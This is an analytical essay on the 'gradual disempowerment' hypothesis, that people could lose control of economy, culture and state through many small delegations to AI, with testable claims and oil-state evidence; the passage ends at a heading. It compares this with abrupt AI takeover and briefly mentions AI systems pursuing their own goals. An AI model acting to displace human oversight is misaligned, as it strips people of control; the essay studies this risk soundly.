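# Gradual disempowerment as a research program: claims, measures and interventions

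## What does the gradual disempowerment argument claim?

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that in the long run people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small delegations to artificial intelligence (AI), without any AI system seizing power. Writers on catastrophic risk from AI had mostly worried that people would use AI to do deliberate harm, for instance with a new bioweapon, or that an AI system with its own goals would abruptly take control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), released in January, argued that a civilisation could avoid both and still end up unable to steer itself. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, presented a shorter version at one of the main machine-learning conferences that July.

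Their argument has six steps:

1. People live within societal systems, large structures such as an economy or a state that their actions shape and that shape their lives in turn. These systems give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two forces keep the systems on people's side: deliberate human steering, and the fact that the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
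3. If AI supplies the labour and thought, both forces weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people. AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems depend on each other, so a failure in one can worsen the others.
6. If the drift goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may become unable even to sustain themselves. The authors count this as an existential catastrophe, which means an irrecoverable loss of humanity's potential, whether or not anyone dies.

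Kulveit and colleagues call a system "aligned" to the degree that it satisfies what people want. They argue that today's governments and markets, though not necessarily just, respond to people to a fair extent, and that AI could remove the causes of this responsiveness.

### Explicit control and implicit alignment

The paper illustrates those causes with coffee. A consumer in a rich country can reliably buy a cup because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas, most of them acting out of self-interest, all help to produce it. She can afford it mainly because she can do work that somebody will pay for. The rest of the economy also consists mostly of people making things for other people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product and payments for labour about 60%, and labour's share has stayed remarkably steady for over a century.

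Explicit control is the deliberate steering of a societal system. The coffee drinker can boycott a brand, pay extra for beans from a grower she approves of, or vote for a party that promises to regulate the trade, and the barista can go on strike. Implicit alignment is the tendency of a societal system to serve people because it cannot run without their labour, thought or consent. Cafés sell drinks that people like without anyone having to campaign for it, because a café without customers closes. The minimum that implicit alignment guarantees can be very low. "Gradual Disempowerment" points out that markets have supported exchanges that most people now find repugnant, and human trafficking persists because human buyers want it.

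Now suppose that machines grow, ship and pour the coffee. The drinker loses her wage and with it her influence over what the economy produces, and the barista's strike loses its force because an AI system can do the job. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of implicit alignment is the more significant of the two and the harder to appreciate, because nobody has ever seen a society without it. That is fair, but the lack of precedent is also a difficulty for their argument, because it means nobody knows how much of people's present good treatment comes from institutions' need for them, and how much from laws, elections and habits that might outlast the need.

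### The economy, culture and the state

Work ties the economy to people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to tasks machines could not do. Kulveit and colleagues draw on Korinek and Stiglitz (2018), *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, for the idea that AI could compete with people at nearly all cognitive work, which would leave them little to move on to. Competition would drive the change, because a company that keeps strict human oversight of its investments and supply chain may lose to one that lets software decide. Employers also have taxes and legal duties for human workers that they do not have for AI systems. Once a task looks likely to be automated, firms and students stop investing in the skill, which speeds up its automation.

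One reply to the argument is that people will own the machines and collect the income. Duvenaud, one of the six authors, responded to this in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025. He compared future owners to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who held the land and the political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth. The comparison only partly supports his response, because by his own account the aristocrats ended up "a little bit poorer in absolute terms", not destitute. He called this "one of the fuzzier parts of this whole story".

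The argument about culture is evolutionary rather than economic. *Gradual Disempowerment* treats ideas, customs and values as variants that compete to spread, and until now every variant has needed human hosts. This limits the damage, because a belief that ruins the community holding it tends to vanish when that community fails. AI systems can now write, recommend and pass on cultural material, and if they come to do most of it, a harmful ideology could persist without people to carry it. The paper's early example is "Sydney", the volatile personality that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models could easily be prompted into the same behaviour. The paper acknowledges that the actual harm was small. It also acknowledges a deeper problem, that culture shapes the preferences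 people would use to judge whether it still serves them.

States need taxpayers, soldiers, police officers and clerks, and they need most people to obey the law without force. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historical sociologist Charles Tilly in attributing responsive government partly to these needs. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services, and those people can refuse an order. As Duvenaud told Wiblin, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." AI could make states less dependent on people in each of these ways. If AI firms come to produce most of the taxable income, governments will have less reason to nurture citizens' productivity, much as rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, have less need to listen to their citizens. Automated surveillance and weapons could leave fewer officers in a position to refuse orders and make effective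 protest rarer. Statutes that AI systems draft and interpret might become too complex for citizens to use without help. Rivalry between countries would push governments to adopt these systems even where they had misgivings.

### Why one system may not rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems can spread harmful influence through the same channels that people usually expect to keep them in check. Governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, but for decades the tobacco industry used its money to shape both legislation and public attitudes. Kulveit and colleagues call this pattern mutual reinforcement, and their strongest example is a policy that many people would propose as a remedy.

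Suppose AI takes over most paid work, and the government taxes the profits and pays every citizen an income. People can buy things again, but they now depend on the government for income that it could withhold. They can no longer put pressure on the government by withholding work or taxes. The state has become responsible for keeping the economy working for people, just as AI reduces its need for them. Other remedies have similar problems. A government that polices AI-made culture on its citizens' behalf gains power over what they see and think. Giving citizens more direct power over the government makes it more exposed to changes in the culture.

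The redistribution case shows that a sensible remedy could backfire, not that it would. Pensioners in many democracies live largely on public money but have kept considerable political influence. A defender of the argument could reply that pensioners are a minority in a society whose workers still pay the taxes, and that nobody has seen a whole electorate live largely on public money. The disagreement is about whether votes and courts keep their force once workers no longer pay the taxes.

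### How much people would lose

The paper distinguishes two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but their share of influence shrinks. Labour's share of income tends towards zero, and people live comfortably on dividends or state payments while AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions, until almost all activity serves purposes unrelated to people. The paper compares the cultural form of this loss to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and exchange have in some ways flourished with modern tools while their cultures remain marginal within modern states.

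In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet even their basic needs. AI operations outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and markets stop supplying goods that take many resources to make. Some things might stay cheap. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a scenario in which people have abundant virtual entertainment but struggle to afford necessities.

The catastrophe is complete only if disempowerment is permanent. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), this requires both that people lose influence and that they permanently lack any realistic means to restore it, which could happen while they are numerous and prosperous. This is a reasonable view of power, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test. Most people would offer rising incomes and better public services as evidence that things are going well, but these do not count against the hypothesis.

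### How it differs from a takeover, and who said it first

In the usual takeover story, one AI system becomes far more capable than people and acts against them. Gradual disempowerment does not require such a jump in capability or an AI that seeks power. Each system may do exactly what its user asks while the combined effect leaves people with less say. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes sudden loss of control as caused by a single agent through a fairly direct path to harm, and gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents and feedback loops. Chin also noted that because the hazard in the gradual case is generally capable AI, which people want, most of the work of managing the risk has to happen later, as AI spreads through society.

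Several parts of the argument are older than the paper. Korinek and Stiglitz had already asked how society could compensate workers whom machines replace. They found that taxation could do it under plausible conditions, and speculated about a "Malthusian destiny" if machines came to exceed human intelligence. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a slow catastrophe in which society gets ever better at pursuing what it can measure, such as reported crime or paper wealth, and loses the ability to steer toward what it wanted. He presented this as what happens if researchers fail at "intent alignment", which means building AI that tries to do what its users want. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if researchers succeed at this.

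Critch and Russell (2023) came closer in *TASRA*, with a fictional story of a "production web", a group of automated companies that trade with each other until they need no human input. Managers adopt helpful software, competition rewards the firms that automate the most, people cannot agree on when to slow down, and the finished web has no commercial reason to protect anyone. The 2025 paper extends the argument to culture and the state, and claims that dependence on people is what has kept the economy, culture and the state in line with human interests.

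Of the earlier accounts, readers most easily confuse gradual disempowerment with the "accumulative" risk described in Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). In that account, many smaller harms, such as manipulation and surveillance, weaken society until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse. Gradual disempowerment requires neither a trigger nor a collapse, so a decade without a collapse would be some evidence against Kasirzadeh's hypothesis but almost none against gradual disempowerment. Chin conflates the two, defining gradual loss of control by its critical event but illustrating it with the economic pathway from Kulveit and colleagues.

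### From an argument to a research program

Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, though they believe people can still intervene. They propose four responses. The first is to measure human influence in each system and watch how changes in one affect the others. The second is to limit AI's influence through required human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and social norms. They expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the more firms and countries gain by evading it. The third is for governments and researchers to strengthen human influence directly, with faster democratic processes, laws that people can understand, and AI delegates that represent a person's interests. The fourth and least developed, which they call system-wide alignment, is research on how a whole civilisation of people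 and machines could keep serving people. They admit that they lack a compelling picture of what success would look like.

The argument also leaves three research questions open: how to distinguish AI that extends a person's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, at what thresholds the loss of influence becomes critical, and how to measure whether an intervention works. Without an answer to the first, researchers cannot tell whether a doctor who consults an AI system has gained or lost influence.

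Duvenaud told Wiblin that the research was in its "beta" stage, and in an online comment called gradual disempowerment "much less shovel-ready as a discipline" than work on AI that turns on its makers. To get it ready, researchers would first need claims that evidence could contradict. Evidence could contradict a claim that governments which stop needing citizens' taxes will cut citizens' rights within a stated period, but not a claim that "institutions might drift". The claims would also have to cover resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario contains only feedback that makes matters worse, and shows a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Events could refute a version that specified how strong the opposition would have to be to halt the slide.

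A useful measure must also be able to show people keeping their influence while AI spreads. "Gradual Disempowerment" suggests, among other measures, counting the major corporate decisions that AI systems make, but that count rises with the use of AI whether or not anyone loses influence. Interventions need a result specified in advance and something to compare it with. A law requiring human sign-off on important decisions could leave officials approving whatever the machine recommends, and a trial that counted only the signatures would make the law look successful.

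## Which parts of the argument can be tested, and what would count against them?

The argument starts from the claim that institutions today look after people partly because they need them, and ends with a forecast about the whole future. A reader could accept the claim and reject the forecast. As Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, evidence for one step on a path to catastrophe does not automatically support the rest of the path. The table divides the argument into five claims and pairs each with the view of someone who rejects it.

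| Claim | What it predicts | What a rival view predicts | Data that could separate them | When the data could exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence: institutions serve people partly because they need them | When a government or firm comes to need a group less, for whatever reason, it treats the group worse | Laws, elections and habits keep treatment steady | Past cases in which need fell sharply while the laws stayed the same | Now, in historical records |
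| Displacement: AI will reduce how much institutions need people | Output holds up when staff leave, and labour's share of income falls | People move to new work and remain hard to replace | Payrolls, the share of tax that comes from wages, the effects of strikes | Partly now, and more each year |
| Drift: institutions that need people less will serve them less | Service worsens some years after an institution replaces its people, though its legal duties stay the same | Votes, courts and custom keep service steady, or AI improves it | Comparisons of similar institutions that automated early and late | Perhaps the 2030s, once some institutions run largely without staff |
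| Coupling: loss of influence in one system speeds its loss in the others | A loss in one system comes before faster losses elsewhere | People who lose influence in one system use another to win it back | Yearly records of several systems in many countries | After a decade or more of such records |
| Irreversibility: beyond some point people could not regain their influence | Past that point, every attempt to regain it fails | Recovery becomes costlier but stays possible | Attempts to take tasks and authority back from AI | Small trials now, a full test never |

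### What the records could show

Historians and political scientists can study the dependence claim today, because governments' need for their citizens has often risen and fallen for reasons unrelated to AI, such as oil discoveries. But the claim is hard to refute, because need is supposed to be only part of the reason governments treat their citizens well. Almost any correlation between need and good treatment therefore supports it, and a country that treats its pensioners well does not count against it. A version that evidence could refute would have to specify the size of the effect. For example, it might predict that a government that loses half its need for citizens' taxes will, within twenty years, spend clearly less on their education than similar governments do. If researchers found twenty such governments and most of them spent as much as their neighbours, that would be good evidence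 against the claim.

A test for displacement needs to measure whether an institution could manage without its people, rather than whether it uses AI. A hospital where every doctor consults an AI system may depend on its doctors as much as it ever did, so a doctors' strike would be more informative than a survey of software use. Raymond Douglas, a co-author of the original paper, posted a list of research projects a few months after it appeared, and in the comments described a period when AI systems are more capable than people but people working with AI do better still. AI use could then rise sharply while the need for people hardly fell. One commenter argued that automating 90% of the tasks captures almost none of the value, because of the long tail of cases that remain. If that is right, displacement could look slight for years and then come quickly, and early figures showing little displacement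 would be poor evidence against it.

Even if institutions treat people well partly because they need them, drift may not follow when that need disappears. Suppose need explains a third of why a government treats its citizens well, and elections explain the rest. When the need disappears, services begin to slip, voters notice, and the government restores the services to stay in office. The drift claim is that such corrections will fall short. Testing it requires institutions that have stopped needing most of their people while the laws governing them stayed the same, and hardly any exist yet. Benefits offices could supply early cases if some automate years before others. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises the possibility that aligned AI would handle many challenges much better than people do, so that handing decisions to it could increase people's effective control. An office that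 decided claims faster and more fairly after replacing its staff, and kept doing so for many years, would be evidence against drift.

Coupling is hard to observe because a single cause could produce all the losses. If AI gets better at office work, news writing and police surveillance in the same decade, people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any one loss causing another. A test therefore needs places where AI has changed one system but not another. For example, two countries' governments might use equally little AI, while AI has displaced many more workers in the first country. If the first government then becomes less responsive to its voters than the second, that would support the coupling claim. If the displaced workers instead vote in greater numbers and win higher taxes on AI firms, that would support the rival view. Douglas expects gradual disempowerment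 to happen alongside other AI problems, including the danger of coups and of AI systems that pursue their own goals, although it is easiest to illustrate with those problems held fixed. A decade of declining responsiveness would then have several possible explanations.

### Why early data fit both the warning and the optimistic view

Relative disempowerment is the main obstacle to testing these claims, because people stay well off while it happens. Optimists expect growth and rising living standards, and people who take the warning seriously expect the same for at least the early decades. Douglas lists several counterarguments that he would like someone to work through properly, including that "the pie of prosperity will grow faster than the human slice will shrink". Even if that proved true, it would do little to show whether people were losing relative power.

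Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year. People receive 60 of them as wages, dividends and pensions, and companies keep the other 40 to reinvest. AI then quadruples output to 400, while people's share falls from 60% to 30%. People now receive 120 units, twice as much as before, while the companies, which AI systems now largely run, keep 280, seven times as much.

If the same thing happens four more times, with output quadrupling and people's share halving each time, people end up with 32 times their original income and less than 2% of what the economy produces. Their income rises whenever output grows by a larger factor than their share shrinks, so it can keep rising while their share heads for zero. These income figures are therefore consistent with both the warning and a forecast of shared prosperity.

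People whose incomes are rising could still lose land. Suppose total income quadruples while people's income only doubles, and companies receive the rest. If people and companies spend the same fixed fraction of their income on land, and the supply of land is fixed, its price quadruples. People can then afford half as much land as before, and companies buy what they give up. If researchers saw households buying twice as many manufactured goods while AI operations outbid them for land, that might be an early stage of absolute disempowerment. If households kept their land, because the law reserved it for them or because companies had no use for it, the optimistic reading would be more plausible.

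Land prices don't measure people's power to change the arrangement. Suppose two countries have exactly the figures above, and voters in each elect a government that promises to raise people's share of income from 30% to 40%. Five years later the share in the first country is 40%. In the second it is still 30%, because companies threatened to move abroad and the government gave way. Living standards were identical on election day, and the difference in influence appeared only when people tried to change their share. Voters often fail to get their way today, so one defeat would show little. Researchers would have to compare how often such promises are kept with how often they were kept before AI took over the work.

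It also matters who directs the 280 units that the companies keep. If a few thousand shareholders do, power has become concentrated, which could be terrible for everyone else, but some people would still be in control. The full warning is about a world where even the shareholders cannot control what happens, and figures on income shares do not distinguish the two cases. A better sign would be whether shareholders who vote for a larger dividend receive it. Douglas expects that property rights will not hold by default, while some people dismiss the whole concern because they think these rights will hold and owners will keep their influence. He complains that many existing models take property rights as given. Those models cannot be used to test whether the rights would last.

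*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over military AI could decrease in subtle steps that nobody detects until people have already ceded their authority. The paper calls for a formal framework that defines gradual disempowerment, and suggests that methods like time-series forecasting or longitudinal studies, which follow the same subjects for years, might then reveal the loss earlier. Such methods work best when researchers know from completed cases which signs came before a bad outcome. Nobody has watched a society lose its influence to AI, so forecasters would have to use patterns from other kinds of cases, which might not carry over.

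### Could people take the influence back?

The irreversibility claim is the hardest to test because people who have not regained their influence after thirty years might still regain it later. Sienicki and Sienicki advise researchers who find that people have not regained influence by some date to report only that. They argue that a claim of permanence needs an explanation of why realistic ways to regain influence would remain unavailable. They also distinguish how much influence people have now from how likely they are to lose it for good. The citizens of an occupied country, for example, may have almost no influence today but a good chance of regaining it.

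Evidence could still refute particular versions of the claim. Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes one, set in a future where AI systems already allocate resources. Human deliberation comes to look slow and expensive, so institutions delegate more. People then lose the ability to do the work themselves, so they can no longer contest what the systems decide, and the loss becomes irreversible.

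The later links in this chain look weaker than the earlier ones. People who cannot do a job can often tell when someone else does it badly, as patients and airline passengers do, and they can relearn skills they have lost. To make the chain refutable, someone would have to state how much capacity a society must lose before it can no longer contest decisions. One society that passed that point and recovered would then refute the claim. Without a stated point, a defender could always reply that the society had not yet lost enough capacity.

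Researchers can already test smaller questions about reversal, and the most useful may be whether an organisation can still return a task to people. A benefits office that uses AI to decide claims could switch the system off for one week each year and have its staff decide them instead. It would record how many staff could still do the work, how long they took to reach their old speed and how many mistakes they made. Someone who believes the irreversibility claim should expect these results to get worse every year, while a sceptic would expect them to get worse at first and then level off, because the office keeps a few experts and a good manual.

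*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists four things that could help people take back authority they have delegated: retained expertise, decision rights that people can contest, independent infrastructure and workable alternatives. The yearly drill mainly tests expertise. The office could test the alternatives by trying to replace its AI supplier and timing the change. A researcher could test decision rights by following claimants who appeal and counting how many reach an official who can overturn the decision.

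Being unable to do a task by hand is often harmless, though. A modern bank could hardly go back to paper ledgers, but its directors can still change its lending rules. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes control at the scale of humanity as the collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. This suggests that a better test is whether people can change the purpose of a delegated task. If a bank's directors instruct the AI system to lend more to small farms and lending shifts within the year, they are in control, however little they know about the software. Someone other than the AI system would have to check that lending had shifted.

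The result of a test also depends on the baseline. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a mathematical paper about a person who takes advice from an AI system, compares how the person fares under the system's influence with what they could have achieved alone at the outset. Under the paper's assumptions, the outcome the person could secure without relying on the advice gets worse over time, even though their goals stay the same. A researcher who instead compared the advice each year with what the person could do alone that year might find it more and more valuable, partly because the person had become less capable without it.

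Good results from such drills would tend to overstate how easily a whole society could reverse automation. An office that has lost its skilled staff can hire from one that kept them, but if every office has automated, there is nobody to hire.

Much of the disagreement about irreversibility is about whether people will notice the loss before they lose the means to respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a gradual process gives people time to understand it as it starts to happen and to respond much better than they could today, with help from powerful AI unless that AI is severely misaligned. The arms-control paper warns that in military systems people may notice too late. Drills would provide some evidence on this. If offices regularly discover that their skills have decayed while they can still retrain people, that would support the more optimistic view, but if they usually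 find out only when the system fails, the warning deserves more weight.

### Is the argument clear enough to test?

Some readers doubt that the argument is definite enough to test. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented below Douglas's list that he could not hold in his head a coherent model of gradual disempowerment that made sense to him and matched the paper's claims, though he said he might be missing something. They had been discussing Douglas's proposal to build more AI that complements human workers. Greenblatt expected full automation to arrive soon anyway. He also thought the forces Douglas described would apply almost as much while people still contributed a lot, so long as AI companies kept much of the control and the gains did not spread widely.

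Douglas replied that some of their differences probably came from deeper assumptions. He guessed that he put more weight than Greenblatt on AI's effects on society and thought the eventual form of advanced AI was easier to influence. He granted that his proposal makes the problem worse in some ways, but thought it basically necessary for a solution. His reply explains why the two disagree but doesn't supply the model that Greenblatt was missing. The five claims help a little in locating the gap. Greenblatt does not seem to dispute displacement, since he expects full automation. He more likely disagrees about drift, and in particular about why institutions that no longer need people would stop serving them if somebody still controls the AI.

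Douglas had already conceded, in the list itself, that he and his co-authors "didn't do a perfect job" of explaining the mechanism. Some readers took the paper to mean mainly that competition will become much more dangerous to people once AI matches their general abilities. He thinks competition is only part of the mechanism. He argues that society already contains influence-seeking patterns of behaviour, with or without machine learning, and that these can be greedy even when nothing competes with them. Technology can also make people self-destructive without giving anyone a competitive advantage, as certain drugs do. He worries that people who reduce the problem to competition will think that dealing with competition solves it.

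A tax authority could test the point about competition, because it has no rival. If competition does all the damage, a tax authority that automates should go on treating people as it did before, but if Douglas is right, its treatment of them may drift anyway. The test is imperfect because governments have internal competition, such as the vote-buying and coalition-building that Douglas mentions. His broader account is also harder to test, since the more mechanisms a theory includes, the easier it is to find one that explains whatever happened. Anyone who uses the tax authority as a test should therefore name the mechanism they expect to cause the drift before the authority automates.

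Critics also think Kulveit and colleagues assume too much when they describe today's societal systems as "fairly aligned" with people. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 policy issues in the United States between 1981 and 2002 and concluded that when a majority of citizens disagrees with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally loses. If institutions were failing most people before AI arrived, a later failure might have little to do with AI.

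In a footnote, Kulveit and colleagues claim only that some degree of alignment exists and that AI threatens it. This is enough to keep the argument valid, since an institution that serves people badly can still come to serve them worse.

According to Gilens and Page, American policy went against the majority during two decades in which the government needed that majority's taxes and the economy needed its labour. Being needed apparently did not give people much say over policy. This counts somewhat against the dependence claim, unless being needed brought them other benefits, such as schools and pensions. A defender who argues this should specify which benefits depend on need and measure those. Researchers would also have to know how government responsiveness was changing before AI. If it was already declining each year, only a faster decline would be evidence for the drift claim.

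## What happened when rulers needed their people less?

Some governments no longer need their citizens' taxes, usually because they have oil revenue. Their record is the closest thing to a test of the dependence and drift claims.

### How oil money might free a government from its citizens

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, credits the modern meaning of "rentier state" to Hussein Mahdavy, who wrote about Iran in 1970, and a later refinement to Hazem Beblawi, who edited a book on the subject with Giacomo Luciani in 1987. By Beblawi's definition, a rentier state receives rents, meaning income well above what the goods cost to produce, directly from foreigners. Only a few people help generate this income, while everybody else distributes or spends it. Oil income usually fits this definition, but income from coffee and wheat doesn't, because farming takes many workers and the money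 goes to private sellers.

The best-known account of how oil weakens citizens' influence is about taxes:

1. A government without oil has to collect taxes from people who can hide their income or resist.
2. To get them to pay, it gives them some say in how it spends the money. Historians have described bargains like this in early modern England and France.
3. Oil revenue arrives, and the government taxes people lightly or not at all.
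4. People who pay little have less reason to demand a say, and the government loses little by refusing them one.

Some country histories fit. Jill Crystal found that the discovery of oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to the merchants. Laurie Brand argued that pressure for political representation grew in Jordan when foreign aid and money sent home by workers abroad fell in the 1980s. John Waterbury, however, saw little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand that governments account for how they used the money. Heavy taxes there caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but no push for democracy. If he is right, step 2 may apply to western Europe rather than to governments in general.

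Oil could also work in other ways, because rulers can spend the revenue on patronage, on crowding out independent organisations, or on police and soldiers. Ross adds a route that bypasses the government's budget. Ordinary economic growth gives people more education and specialised jobs, and so more bargaining power against elites, but oil can make a country rich without these changes. This route is the closest to what Kulveit and colleagues fear from AI, except that AI would take away bargaining power that workers already have.

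### Do oil states end up less democratic?

Ross tested the rentier theory on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He rated each state's political institutions from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and measured its reliance on oil by fuel exports as a share of gross domestic product (GDP). He controlled for average income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD group of rich countries, and the state's own rating five years earlier. For each percentage point of GDP from fuel exports, the rating five years later was about 0.035 points lower. A state with fuel exports of about 45% of GDP, like Angola or Kuwait in 1995, would lose 1.5 points. Exports of food and other farm goods had no such effect, as the theory predicts.

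Oil also makes a country richer, and richer countries tend to be more democratic, which offsets part of the loss. Take a country of 20 million people with an average income of $1,720, the mean in Ross's sample, that starts exporting $10 billion of oil a year. Oil is now 22.5% of a larger economy, which lowers the country's democracy score by 0.78 points, while the higher income raises it by about 0.24, for a net loss of 0.54. If average income had been $8,000, the same oil would have lowered the score by only 0.16 points. Higher incomes may give less protection to the rich countries that are likely to automate first, because their AI revenue could be far larger relative to their economies than oil revenue was in this example.

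Ross then looked for the mechanism. He added measures of taxation, spending and military strength to his model one at a time and recorded how much each one reduced oil's estimated harm. If a measure captures how oil does its damage, adding it should shrink that estimate.

| Measure added | States | Change in oil's estimated harm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of government revenue from personal, corporate and sales taxes | 104 | 17% smaller |
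| Government consumption as a share of GDP | 110 | 7% smaller |
| Government's share of the whole economy | 111 | None |
| Military spending as a share of national income | 101 | 6% smaller |
| Military personnel as a share of the labour force | 105 | 7% larger |

States that relied more on taxes were more democratic. Taxes accounted for more of the effect than any other measure here, but only about a sixth of it. The link between taxes and democracy also faded when Ross allowed two or three years between the tax and the political change, so he inferred that people respond to tax rises right away or not at all. This only weakly supports the theory that taxpayers and rulers strike a lasting bargain, though a crude measure of taxation would also hide part of a real effect.

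The comparison between countries has a more basic weakness, which Ross noted in a footnote. Oil states also differ from other states in their histories and neighbours, and these differences could explain why they are less democratic. A fixed-effects model reduces this problem by comparing each country only with itself at other times. When Ross ran one, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect, so the remaining association could plausibly be due to chance.

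In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used this point to challenge the whole theory. Using data from 1800 to 2006 and fixed effects, they found no evidence that oil kept countries authoritarian. They also followed 53 resource-reliant states over time and concluded that resources had helped democracy or made no difference in 45 of them, and might have harmed it in the other eight.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and agreed with Haber and Menaldo about the years before the 1970s. This concedes little, because no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, so most of the two centuries could reveal nothing about oil. From 1940 to 1980, countries above the $100 threshold became democracies at almost the same rate as the rest. After 1980, the rest did so more than twice as often, or five times as often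 with a $500 threshold. The post-1980 effect held with fixed effects and for every break year they tried between 1982 and 1990. They also objected that Haber and Menaldo's count of 53 states had no control group. The oil states had become slightly more democratic, but states without oil had democratised much more.

Their explanation for the break is a change in who received the oil profits. Until the late 1960s, seven large Western companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. In the 1970s governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms, and began keeping the profits themselves. If having oil were enough to harm democracy, the harm should also appear in the earlier period. Instead it appears when governments can live on the money, as we should expect if the dependence claim is right. But the change also coincided with a worldwide wave of transitions to democracy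 that mostly bypassed the Middle East, for reasons that may have had little to do with oil. Fixed effects remove whatever is constant about a country, but not a cause that starts to matter in the same decade as the nationalisations.

Other studies found less harm from oil. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, used several time-series methods and found no robust long-run effect of oil rents per person on ratings of political institutions, civil liberties and political rights. Treisman, in *Oil and Democracy in Russia*, concluded that even a large rise in mineral income has only a minor effect on the political regime where an oil industry already exists. The damage may come with the first oil money, or there may never have been much damage.

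Government-held oil money probably helped some authoritarian rulers stay in power after about 1980, but the size of the effect is uncertain and taxes explain only part of it. This gives some support to the dependence claim but much less to drift. The gradual disempowerment argument predicts that people who already have political influence will lose it, while most of the disputed evidence is about dictatorships that failed to become democracies. After 1976 the oil states also became more democratic on average, though more slowly than the others.

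Venezuela is closer to that prediction. It held competitive elections for four decades after 1958 while exporting large amounts of oil. Its democracy then decayed under Hugo Chávez and his successor, and oil may have helped to finance the end of competitive elections. Both sides can therefore cite the case.

Ratings of democracy also leave out much of what people want from a government. The rulers of the Gulf monarchies give their citizens little power but have often provided free health care, cheap fuel and secure public jobs. Foreigners do most of the work in several of these countries and have far fewer rights than citizens, which is the opposite of what we would expect if being needed earned people good treatment. A defender of the dependence claim could answer that the state needs foreign workers as a group but can replace any one of them from abroad. That is reasonable, but it changes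 the claim. People would then be protected by being hard to replace and having some standing from which to bargain, and that standing is a matter of citizenship rather than economics.

### Does paying tax make people watch their government?

An experiment can test whether the tax bargain works through people's beliefs about where public money comes from, which national statistics can't show. In a study published in 2013, Laura Paler randomly assigned nearly 1,900 people in a district of Central Java, Indonesia, to receive information that emphasised either the taxes they paid or the windfalls, such as natural-resource revenue, that their local government received. People in the tax group were more willing to monitor the budget and to take political action against the incumbent.

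Jonathan Weigel studied tax collection in Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The provincial government sent collectors into a random selection of neighbourhoods, where most residents had never received a formal tax demand. The share of owners who paid the property tax rose from 0.1% to 11.6%. Residents of the taxed neighbourhoods were also about five percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting with the government or submit an evaluation of its work, an increase of roughly 30%. Attending took time and money, so this is better evidence than a survey answer.

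The result doesn't hold everywhere. Brandon de la Cuesta and colleagues ran six experiments in Ghana and Uganda and found that people were about as willing to hold leaders to account for oil money or foreign aid as for taxes. Many people there apparently regarded all public money as theirs. If so, AI revenue need not make citizens passive, provided they believe they have a claim on it.

These studies all measure what citizens do in the weeks or months after a change. None shows that rulers respond, or that lifelong taxpayers would stop following what their government does if they no longer owed taxes. Testing the second point would require a place that abolishes taxes its residents are used to paying. Some cities or regions may do so if AI revenue grows, and a researcher could record attendance at budget meetings beforehand.

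### Norway kept its taxpayers

Norway is the standard counterexample to the rentier theory, and Douglas lists it among the cases worth studying, as "a non-rentier state". In 1995 fuel exports were 13.5% of its GDP, a larger share than the 12% Ross recorded for Iran in 1983. Ross's estimate implies that this would lower Norway's score on the democracy scale by about half a point, but Norway has remained one of the most democratic countries in the world.

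One explanation for why Norway stayed democratic after it found oil is that its political institutions were already established. It had adopted a constitution in 1814 and given women the vote in 1913, before companies discovered its first big oil field in 1969. By then it had parties, unions, courts and newspapers that could fight over the money in public. This is the result we would expect if laws and habits keep institutions in line.

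But Norway's government also kept relying on its taxpayers. It has put the oil revenue into a fund since 1996, and since 2001 it has followed a rule that limits withdrawals to roughly the fund's expected return. Norwegians still pay some of the highest taxes in the world, and most adults work. The dependence claim is about governments that no longer rely on their people, and Norway's never reached that point. Its history shows that a democracy can choose to keep relying on its citizens when it has an alternative, but not what happens when a democracy stops relying on them.

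The choice also matters because, according to the gradual disempowerment argument, competition will push governments away from such restraint. Norway could hold back because its oil income did not depend on spending the money quickly, and no rival gained an advantage when it saved. A government that refused to automate its army or civil service might lose more by holding back. A better test would come if Norway's fund grew so large that its returns paid for most of the budget. Researchers could then see whether parliament cut taxes, and whether voters who paid less became less active.

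### The British aristocracy lost power but kept its land

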